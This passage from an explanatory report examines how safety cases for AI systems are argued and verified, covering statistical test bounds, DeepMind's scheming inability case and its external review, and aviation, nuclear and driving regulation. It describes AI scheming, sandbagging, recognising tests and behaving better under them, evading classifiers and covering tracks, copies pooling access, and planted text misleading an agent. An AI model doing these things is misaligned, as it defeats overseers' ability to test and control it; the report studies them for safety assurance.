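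Now suppose the monitor also catches 29 out of 29 real errors made by an older version of the agent. A monitor that misses 1% of such errors would catch all 29 about 75% of the time, but one that misses more than 10% would do so less than 5% of the time. The weight of this evidence is then at least (0.75 − 0.05) / (0.75 + 0.05), or about 0.88, which is about ten times the weight of the 300 invented errors.

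The probabilities in such a calculation are partly guesses, so the second decimal place means little. The calculation is useful because it requires the team to estimate P(*E* | not *C*), and a team that believes in its system may never have asked how a bad system would have done in the same test. The weight is also different from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer who was 99% sure of the claim beforehand will still be 99% sure after seeing evidence with a weight of zero.

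### Fixing the plan before the results

Retesting a system until it passes can make a 95% confidence level worthless, and choosing which properties to verify after seeing what a verifier can prove has a similar effect. A plan written beforehand lets the reader detect both. If the plan lists 20 properties and the developer reports proofs of 12, the reader can see that eight proofs are missing.

For tests, the plan should state where the cases come from, how many there are, who decides whether an output is wrong and how many failures the system may have. It should also specify what happens after a failed batch, including how many more attempts the developer may make. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes calculating such stopping rules from a statistical model of the operating conditions, after the developer chooses the required quality and significance level. For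 a proof, the plan should give the exact property, the range of inputs, the time limit and what the developer will do if the tool runs out of time.

SMIRK offers a small example of good practice. Its detector, YOLOv5, reports a detection only when the confidence score exceeds a threshold, and changing the threshold changes the number of misses and false detections. Borg and colleagues used the same threshold, 0.448, on their internal test data and on the separate verification data, so they avoided picking a new one to make the final results look better.

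In SACE, the team plans the tests before running them and must log what was done, when and by whom. SACE doesn't require the developer to give anyone else a copy of the plan before testing starts. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement, since a regulator who already holds the plan doesn't have to trust the date on it. The developer should still be free to change the plan for a good reason, with a dated note of which results the team had already seen. Engineers should also keep exploring the system outside the plan. Any failure they find belongs in the safety case, but unplanned successes shouldn't count towards the statistical bound.

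### Ten required entries

The table below has ten entries, based on these requirements and the weaknesses in the earlier examples. The last column fills them in for one claim about the invented water plant, with some further invented details.

| Entry | What it lets a reviewer judge | Water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and target | Whether the system is safe enough | Wrong doses within the hard limit cause badly treated water to reach customers on at most one day in 10,000 |
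| Methods considered and rejected | Whether the developer avoided stronger evidence | Proof about the agent: nobody can specify the right dose for all river water. Testing alone: it takes seven months, and the agent changes every three |
| Match between result and claim | Whether the evidence is about the right thing | Tests measure the agent's errors and the monitor's misses. A calculation combines them with failures of the fixed dose |
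| Assumptions and their evidence | What would make the result wrong | Simulated days resemble real ones: a month of trial doses at the plant. Old errors resemble new ones: engineers compare the sizes of errors on unusually difficult days |
| Coverage gaps | What nobody has checked | Chemical spills, and misleading text that an attacker plants in the operators' notes |
| Tool trust | Whether the tools could hide a failure | The simulator reproduces a year of chlorine readings that its builders hadn't seen. The scoring program flags all 100 wrong doses planted in a trial run |
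| Independence | Whether one mistake could affect several results | A second chemist judges the trial doses. The monitor has its own sensor. The developers never see the test days |
| Plan fixed before results | Whether the developer selected the results | The regulator holds the plan: 3,000 days, no errors allowed, one attempt for each version |
| Residual risk | What the operator is accepting | About one bad day in 17,000, plus the risk from the coverage gaps |
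| Triggers for review | When the case stops being valid | A new version of the agent, a changed monitor, river water outside the stated range, or two real errors in a year |

Working out the residual risk shows that the developer needs more evidence. The 29 old errors support a miss rate of at most 10%, which uses up the whole allowance of one bad day in 10,000 and leaves no room for errors in the fixed dose. If the chemists estimate that the fixed dose is wrong on 1% of the days when it takes over, the total rises to about one bad day in 9,200 and misses the target. The developer can meet the target by finding 59 old errors instead of 29, provided the monitor catches them all. The upper bound on its miss rate then falls to 5%, and the total falls to about one bad day in 17,000. The figure for the fixed dose is the chemists' judgement, so unlike the two statistical bounds it has no confidence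 level.

The entry on coverage gaps raises a larger problem because this safety case relies on the agent being right on 99.9% of days. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety cases by how much credit they take for the AI's good behaviour, and this one takes a lot. An attacker who can plant text in the operators' notes might cause an error whenever they like, which would make the agent's record on ordinary days irrelevant. Only the monitor and the fixed dose would remain, and together they could fail on about 6% of the days with an attack. The developer could stop the agent from reading free text, or limit the claim to days without an attack and write a separate claim for the others.

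The last trigger comes from the claimed error rate. If the agent makes errors on 0.1% of days, it should have two or more such days in only about one year in 20. Two in a year wouldn't prove the claim false, but they would be a good reason to re-examine it without waiting for customers to fall ill.

Completing all ten entries takes work. Borg and colleagues found that even SMIRK, which handles only a very limited set of conditions, needed a large safety case. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of documentation. Developers will be tempted to have a language model write the entries, and Barrett and colleagues worry that such documents can look coherent even when nobody responsible for the system understands them.

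They therefore propose that the decision-maker also write a short safety case about their own understanding. It must show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it, and it must list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities for an invented robotics company but haven't yet given them to anyone. At the water plant, a regulator could ask the manager what would happen to the one-in-17,000 figure if the monitor and the agent began sharing a sensor. A manager who understands the case would say that the figure would no longer hold, because the two could fail together.

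## Do these arguments work for general-purpose frontier models?

The model behind the water plant's agent could probably also write software or draft a contract, but the plant's operator has to justify only one use of it. A company that releases the same model to the public has to consider whatever people decide to do with it. Considering all these uses is hardest for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

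### What changes with a general-purpose model

Nobody can write a reliable operational profile for a model with no fixed purpose, because people find new uses for it after release. They also connect models to *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Scaffolding can make a model much more capable, so test results for the bare model can go out of date even if the developer never changes the model.

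General-purpose frontier models also lack an agreed specification. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue by comparison instead, claiming that a model is no worse than the people or software now doing the job. Nobody formally certified those people or that software, so the comparison can support a claim about added risk but doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

Frontier developers update their models often, and customers may have no control over when. Barrett and colleagues point out that customers would find it easier to argue for the safety of their own products if developers supplied a safety case for the model as a component, which they don't currently do.

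Frontier models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which a mechanical system such as a brake cannot do.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds, which they explain by comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby who can't walk. In a control argument, he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, he is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner takes a security manager's word that the diamond is safe. Each kind of argument would depend on different verification approaches.

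| Argument | Claim | Verification it would rest on | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Tests of dangerous abilities | Nobody can get more out of the system than the testers did |
| Control | It couldn't cause one under the restrictions around it | Runtime verification, with proofs about the simpler restrictions | Neither the system nor its users can get round the restrictions |
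| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended | Statistical verification, perhaps with some partial proofs | It behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | Statistical evidence about the adviser's past judgements | The adviser is also right and honest about questions that people can't check |

An inability argument relies on tests, but the usual statistical bound doesn't fit it because the developer needs to know the best the model can do, whoever is using it. A model that fails 2,995 times with one prompt may succeed with another. Testers choose proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. For example, a proxy task might be to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapons. Clymer and colleagues recommend then training the model on human demonstrations of the task. If it still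 fails, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. Testers can also try easier versions of the task to see how far the model is from succeeding.

Such tests can provide strong evidence about weak models. Clymer and colleagues expect them to be of little use for a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, because it would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The developer would then have to rely on one of the other three kinds of argument.

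Testing has to establish more in a trustworthiness argument, because the argument covers everything the model might do. Clymer and colleagues name two familiar problems: failures too rare to appear in tests, and users who together search harder for weaknesses than the testers did. Of the sixteen specific arguments they rate, none gets the top rating on all three of their criteria, which are practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

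Their method for a whole safety case is also compositional. The developer lists the unacceptable outcomes and divides the deployment into subsystems, such as an agent with its monitor. The developer then assesses the risk from each subsystem alone, and then from subsystems acting together.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. A team of outside reviewers later examined it in detail, and Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) published the results as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The argument comes down to three steps:

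1. To cause severe harm, a model with the wrong goals needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm, even if it has the wrong goals.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps without DeepMind having to find out what the model's goals are, which would be much harder. DeepMind based the high standard for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people.

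DeepMind supported the second step with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers found that the stealth tests varied greatly in how much evidence they provided.

| Stealth test | What the model had to do | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Find a chance to break the rules, then alter or delete the traces | Among the two most informative |
| Evading a classifier | Word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it | Among the two most informative |
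| Strategic rule-breaking | Break rules covertly over a long task | Limited, since a poor planner would also fail |
| Oversight pattern | Act covertly around a pattern of oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without the person noticing | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two most informative tests. DeepMind concluded that the model was worse at stealth than people, but conceded that it had tested very few people and that their results were noisy. In the decision test, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This result offers little reassurance, although the reviewers think the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

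In the situational awareness tests, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of the eleven tests, it had to realise that it needed to change a settings file to finish its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably do these things. DeepMind concluded that models with such results were "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and expected the case to cover immediate successors within four months.

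### What the tests could support

The reviewers used the Assurance 2.0 method for weighing evidence but gave verdicts in words rather than probabilities, which would have been too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts for stealth and situational awareness.

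One reason is that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are versions of the same test, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Another is that the tests record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it but doesn't act, or from one that uses tools poorly. If poor tool use caused the failures, a successor that uses tools better could pass without being any more aware of its situation.

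The tests also mostly examined the model alone. The reviewers describe a deployed system with eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, access rules and human supervisors. A model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if its prompt contains the answer. Stealth can also come from the larger system, when several harmless-looking actions combine into a harmful one. Limits on each copy of a model also don't necessarily limit what all the copies can do together. The reviewers warn that many copies, each with access to only a few systems, might together have nearly the access of a network administrator. This is the same compositional problem as in the braking example, but with many more parts and few written contracts.

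The first step of DeepMind's argument is weaker still. The reviewers use the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to show that someone can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight without any stealth. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after sending out over four million mistaken orders in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

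Both cases undermine the premise on which DeepMind based its standard for stealth, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But both were accidents, and DeepMind was discussing scheming, so they don't prove that a scheming model could do the same. DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than scheming. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments about other routes to harm. They also think DeepMind should have to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, because a model with only one of them might still be dangerous.

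In one of their invented scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated, but mistakenly leaves the agent with a privileged account and open internet access. The agent needs hacking and planning skills to reach real systems, but not necessarily stealth or situational awareness, so the harm could occur even if all of DeepMind's conclusions about those two abilities were correct. The failed assumption is that the sandbox was isolated. Engineers can check this directly, unlike a model's intentions, and a developer who tests dangerous abilities should include evidence of the isolation in the safety case.

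The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. They praised its clear structure and the publication of the tests. Other developers often provide less to review. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why they think their test results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber risks.

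### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In a test of ability, such a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In a test of behaviour, it might behave better than it would in use.

DeepMind listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness among the possible objections to its case. The reviewers complain that it still treated the results as reliable without using any technique to rule out sandbagging. They also consider the reasoning circular, because a model aware enough to sandbag would have a motive to fail tests of awareness.

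A defender could reply that models are unlikely to go from clumsy to perfectly deceptive in one generation. If earlier models could barely use a settings file to their advantage, testers would expect to see some successes before flawless concealment. This is a fair point, but it requires results from a series of models and weakens as the gaps between generations grow.

Sandbagging also affects both parts of DeepMind's second step. The stealth tests and the awareness tests are separate argument legs, since either could show that the model lacks an ability it needs. But both legs rely on the model having performed as well as it could, and adding tests to either leg can't remove doubt about that.

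Clymer and colleagues recommend training on demonstrations, which is a better response than running more tests because it pushes the model to show what it can do. But the demonstrations may not include the model's best strategy, the training may fail for technical reasons, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand well when the method works.

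Tests of behaviour are harder to repair. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while the tests it doesn't recognise are just like real tasks. If the tests show no failures, the developer has to divide the usual 95% bound by 1 − *q*, the same correction as for a judge who misses a share *q* of failures.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on misbehaviour in use after 2,995 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
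|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 0.2% | About 6,000 |
| 90% | 1% | About 30,000 |
| 99% | 10% | About 300,000 |
| All | No bound | No number is enough |

More tests help only if the developer knows which row applies. Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this count is only a minimum, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. The assumption about unrecognised tests is also optimistic. A test in which the model could steal a password probably looks more artificial than one in which it corrects spelling. The unrecognised tests may therefore be mostly the harmless ones, and running more of them would reveal little about how the model behaves when it could do damage.

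It would be better to draw the tests from another source, such as replayed tasks from real use, and to compare the results with the model's record after release. A developer should also measure how well the model recognises tests before and after any training meant to improve its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who quotes such a figure in a safety case needs to show that the model didn't also get better at spotting tests.

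### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives developers another source of evidence, and a monitor can search the text for dangerous plans. When Clymer and colleagues rated their sixteen arguments in 2024, the one based on written reasoning was among the top three overall.

The argument assumes that a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down in a form others can understand. This could be false if the text is only loosely connected to whatever produces the answer. A developer can test the connection by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. But the result applies only to the model version tested and to tasks of similar difficulty, because a model may need to write out its reasoning for hard problems but not easy ones.

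Developers can also lose this evidence through their own design choices. Feakins and colleagues give the example of new designs that perform better but obscure the model's reasoning, and they want managers to consider that risk before development begins. If a developer waits until release to write the safety case, a design choice made months earlier may already have removed the only readable evidence of the model's plans.

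### Do frontier safety cases start too late?

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that safety cases for frontier models, made at the time of release, rest mostly on testers not finding anything seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but to argue that an aircraft is safe, they also point to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards before training and keep working on the list until they retire the model. For each hazard, the developer first tries to eliminate it, then to reduce it, and records the remaining risk and who accepted it. They sketch this process for the danger that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this ability from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant material.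 The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk.

They also complain that frontier safety cases cover too few kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. A model that flatters its users might cause psychological harm to many people without reaching that threshold.

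Clymer and colleagues could answer that they openly chose a narrow scope and accept that developers can write safety cases about other harms. A narrow case is acceptable if it is clearly labelled as one. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to support a general claim that the model is safe, which the wording of DeepMind's top claim would allow.

The complaint about timing is stronger, but frontier developers can't simply copy aircraft engineers. Engineers know fairly well how a part's thickness affects its strength, but developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, and it can't replace tests of the finished product. Starting early still gives developers more options. Before training, they can keep a design whose reasoning people can read or leave some dangerous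 material out of the training data. A week before release, their main options are to add safeguards or delay the release.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some work on frontier safety cases, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute, briefly discusses development. Their own example is only a sketch, and its evidence comes from published research instead of the records of a real model.

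### Does writing a safety case distort judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to making safety cases the main public document about AI risk. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, which harms their thinking. He expects their company to continue even if they can't make a good case, so they will be under pressure to produce a flattering one.

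He would prefer a *risk report*, which collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. It wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it and comment on anything the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt considers the best argument against his proposal, that the burden of proof should be on the developer. When evidence is scarce, a company's inability to show that its model is safe is a reason to stop, but a report that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to go ahead. A company that only has to report evidence also has a motive not to look for it. He agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that it would work in practice, because he expects companies to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing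 out the flaws would make anyone act. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he considers what a really strong safety case might have to show, such as a chance below 0.25% that the company ever causes an existential catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers have long complained about "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made. A proper safety case, they say, involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. One reader of Greenblatt's post doubts that calling the document a risk report would make its authors much more willing to write about extreme dangers.

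DeepMind's case gives some support to both sides. DeepMind listed serious objections to its own argument and still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Greenblatt worries about this kind of reasoning. But DeepMind also had to write down the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which a collection of test results might never have included. This gave the reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

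A safety case and a risk report can be combined. Greenblatt himself suggests that a company could write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others would criticise it. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. But if the ministry rejected them as a replacement, its decision is a weak argument against using both.

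The reviewers of DeepMind's case did something similar. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases criticising the tests, the reliance on human oversight and the lack of evidence about DeepMind's own processes. The work took six people about a day a week for three months, and produced only the first round of what could have been a longer exchange. DeepMind had claimed that its case would cover successors for four months, so even if a review of this length had begun on the day of publication, only one month would have remained when it finished.

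## How do regulators in other industries judge a choice of verification method?

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no power to stop a release. In aviation, nuclear power and road transport, an authority with that power examines the developer's evidence. These authorities differ in how freely they let developers choose a verification method, and in what they do when the evidence is inadequate.

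### When proof may replace testing in aviation

Companies that write software for airliners usually get it approved by following the standard DO-178C, which replaced the 1992 standard DO-178B in late 2011. The standard lists objectives, and the developer must provide evidence for each. Developers start with requirements for the aircraft system and derive high-level software requirements from them, then low-level requirements and a design. Programmers turn these into source code, which a compiler translates into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. At each step, someone must check that the result agrees with the step before.

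The approach has a good record. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that no deaths since 1992 had been blamed on software that failed to implement its requirements. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The record also doesn't count deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent accidents, including the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the flight-control software MCAS, involved parts that met their requirements but interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

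Under DO-178B, developers had to test the object code. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets them replace some of those tests with formal proofs. While a committee was still drafting the supplement, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) explained what a developer would have to show before making that replacement. The table applies the paper's conditions to the invented water plant's gateway, which never passes on a chlorine dose above a hard limit.

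| What the developer must show | What this means for the gateway |
|---|---|
| The notation has an exact mathematical meaning | The limit is an inequality with stated units and rounding |
| The proof method is sound | It never reports that the limit holds when it might not |
| Every assumption is justified | If the proof assumes that requests arrive as ordinary numbers, something must reject the others |
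| The formal property is at least as strict as the written requirement | The property is about the dose sent to the pump, not just the dose requested |
| The property still holds after translation into object code | The compiler hasn't changed how the program compares the dose with the limit |

The last condition is easy to overlook. Engineers usually prove properties of the source code because it is easier to analyse, but the pump runs the object code. They therefore have to show that compilation preserved the property, for example by analysing the compiler's output.

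Developers who replace tests also lose a useful by-product of testing. DO-178C requires them to measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the program the tests ran. If no test reached some piece of code, a test may be missing, a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no business being there. A proof covers every input, so this measurement no longer makes sense, but the last two problems can still occur. DO-333 replaces it with four checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

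- Every requirement has a complete proof, and every assumption in the proof is justified.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output.
- Each output depends only on the inputs that the designers intended.
- Reviewers have looked for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

If nobody has decided what the gateway should do when the agent sends no request, the program might keep repeating the last dose for days. It would never exceed the hard limit, so the proof would be correct, but the second check should reveal the missing requirement. That check can't find every omission, because it compares the requirements with one another and not with everything the plant needs. People have to do the last check because any automatic tool precise enough to be practical would miss some unwanted code.

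Developers who use proof still need to test their software. Brown and colleagues say that testing will remain mandatory and the main way to verify object code, although analysis can replace it for some properties, such as the longest time a program can take to run. Airbus combines proof and testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write a contract for each small piece of code, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. These proofs replaced tests of the individual pieces, but Airbus still tests how the pieces work together, including their timing and their use of the hardware.

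Airbus started using this method under DO-178B, so the company had to persuade the authorities to accept it as an alternative. Moy and Ledinot report that the method takes less effort overall than testing each piece, especially during maintenance. This is plausible because a tool can repeat proofs automatically after a change, but Airbus engineers helped write the article.

Dassault's experiments with business jets used proof differently, to strengthen arguments that engineers had made by hand. Its flight-control software contains a few hundred conditions that must hold even when inputs are abnormal. Tests for these were expensive to design and inconclusive, so engineers had justified the conditions manually. Automated analysis proved about 85% of them by tracking ranges of values through the program, and theorem provers were used for the rest. Comparing the cost of these proofs with the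 cost of testing would be misleading, because the engineers had not been relying on tests for these conditions.

Developers and authorities couldn't tell from the rules alone what good evidence looked like, so NASA paid for worked examples. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller produced them by applying three kinds of formal method to the same flight guidance system.

### Machine learning on aircraft

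Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three industry engineers, compare American and European policy in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 conference paper. They point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage and reveal almost nothing. In addition, no one can trace a particular weight back to a requirement.

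The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *learning assurance*, which extends the usual checks to the training data, the training process and the finished model. Developers have to test the model on independent data and put a numerical limit on how much worse it might perform on new inputs. They also have to show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it. If they later change the hardware, they have to work out which evidence is still valid.

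EASA also restricts where developers can use machine learning. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an EASA policy that at first allows no machine learning at levels A or B. EASA accepts only models trained on labelled examples before they go into service, and a model doesn't get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

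The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

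The FAA and EASA disagree about a draft international standard for machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). The FAA worries that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the model that ends up on the aircraft too little. It wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely its data cover the possible inputs. Rushby made a similar objection to integrity levels. The FAA's objection is good for any claim about a failure rate, but EASA also asks for performance measurements, so the two positions are closer than the dispute suggests.

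Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the drafting committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for more critical software.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation. The FAA had no draft policies on aircraft certification open for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

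### Two legs for nuclear software

British nuclear inspectors are less willing to let one kind of evidence replace another. When a reactor's safety depends heavily on software, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the safety argument to have two legs. The first, *production excellence*, is evidence that the supplier built the software well by following accepted standards, running a proper quality assurance programme and testing every function.

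The other leg is *independent confidence-building measures*, in which people who don't work for the supplier examine the finished software, analyse its code and assess the testing. If the inspectors find a weakness in how the supplier produced the software, the operator has to add measures that make up for that particular weakness, and a general promise of more testing may not be enough.

The best-known example is Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk that began generating electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system uses software to monitor the plant and shut the reactor down if something goes wrong. Westinghouse supplied the system, and the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, arranged independent checks. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare the code with its specification. Others compared the source code with the contents of the system's memory chips to check for translation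 errors, which DO-333 also addresses. Engineers also ran dynamic tests, feeding simulated plant events into the system and comparing its responses with the expected ones.

The original target for Sizewell B's software-based primary protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the final claim was only one in 1,000. The regulator accepted this after a new analysis of the whole plant showed that the lower reliability was enough. The plant also has a secondary protection system that doesn't use software.

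Weakening the claim from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 cut the number of representative tests needed without a failure, at 99% confidence, from about 46,000 to about 4,600. More importantly, the regulator didn't accept weak evidence for the original claim. The operator claimed less for the software and had to show that the rest of the plant could tolerate the higher failure rate, much as the water plant's developer could settle for a higher miss rate from the monitor.

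### Safety cases for automated driving

Car regulators both review documents and test vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The manufacturer must explain to the approval authority how the system stays safe when parts fail and in difficult traffic, and show that it has processes for managing safety throughout the system's life. Assessors audit this material and then test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The UN has since drafted broader rules for automated driving, in which the manufacturer's safety case and an audit of its safety management are central.

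Auditing a manufacturer's management is useful because inspectors can test a car in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet, and they need some reason to believe that the manufacturer looked for the others. But good management is indirect evidence about a vehicle, so an audit can't replace the tests.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, gives more guidance on how to choose evidence. It lists topics the safety case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle or prescribe a verification method. The topics are graded by how free the developer is to skip them. Some are mandatory, and developers can omit a "highly recommended" one only if they give a reason. An independent assessor then checks whether the safety case meets the standard.

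A developer may therefore rely on simulation, but has to explain why the simulator is good enough. AMLAS takes a similar approach, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee drafting the aviation standard drew on both.

| Regime | What the developer must justify | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation software | That the evidence meets each objective, and that any proof replacing a test is sound and rests on justified assumptions | Checks the evidence against the standard, and agrees new methods case by case |
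| British nuclear software | That the supplier worked well, that outsiders have checked the finished software, and that extra measures cover any weakness | Assesses both legs against the reliability claimed |
| Automated driving under UN rules | That the design handles hazards, and that the company can manage safety for the life of the system | Audits the documents and the company's processes, then tests the vehicle |

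### Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

All these regimes produce a lot of documentation, but the Nimrod disaster shows that it can be worth little. Fourteen people died when a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a matter of documenting what they thought everyone already knew.

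According to the review, BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, still signed off the work. A regulator who confirmed only that the project had a hazard list, a safety case and an independent check would have found nothing wrong.

Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, which describes the Nimrod team well. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a good safety case includes this search, because its writers have to record and answer challenges to each step. The reply is sound in principle, and a written argument gives critics something definite to attack, but this works only if the critics can find the flaws.

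Rushby asks how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice if someone slightly altered a sound safety case so that its argument no longer worked. He also cites a study by William Greenwell and colleagues, who found flaws in several real safety cases. An assessor therefore needs the time and skill to follow the reasoning. Safety cases aren't necessarily worse than the alternatives, though, since a flawed argument may be just as hard to notice when a standard leaves it unstated.

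Leveson's objection also applies less strongly to a standard that fixes the required evidence beforehand, because the developer has less room to choose. Rushby thinks such standards provide a solid minimum and contain a lot of accumulated experience. But they change slowly, as aviation's long wait for a machine-learning standard shows, and they may demand too much of one part of a system and too little of another.

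### What AI developers can borrow

DO-333's conditions transfer to AI almost unchanged, because they concern proofs rather than aircraft. They best suit the conventional software around a model, such as the water plant's gateway or the medicines chatbot's approval rule. A developer who proves something about a neural network should meet them too, though it would be harder. Verifiers for neural networks sometimes give wrong answers, so a developer can't establish that a tool's results are sound just by naming a well-known one.

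Nuclear regulators' demand for independent checks on the finished product also applies to AI, and the review of DeepMind's safety case was a small example. Production excellence is harder to demand of AI developers, because there are no standards for training a frontier model comparable to the established ones for writing reactor software. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers who claim extremely low failure rates also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which the two consider infeasible for machine learning.

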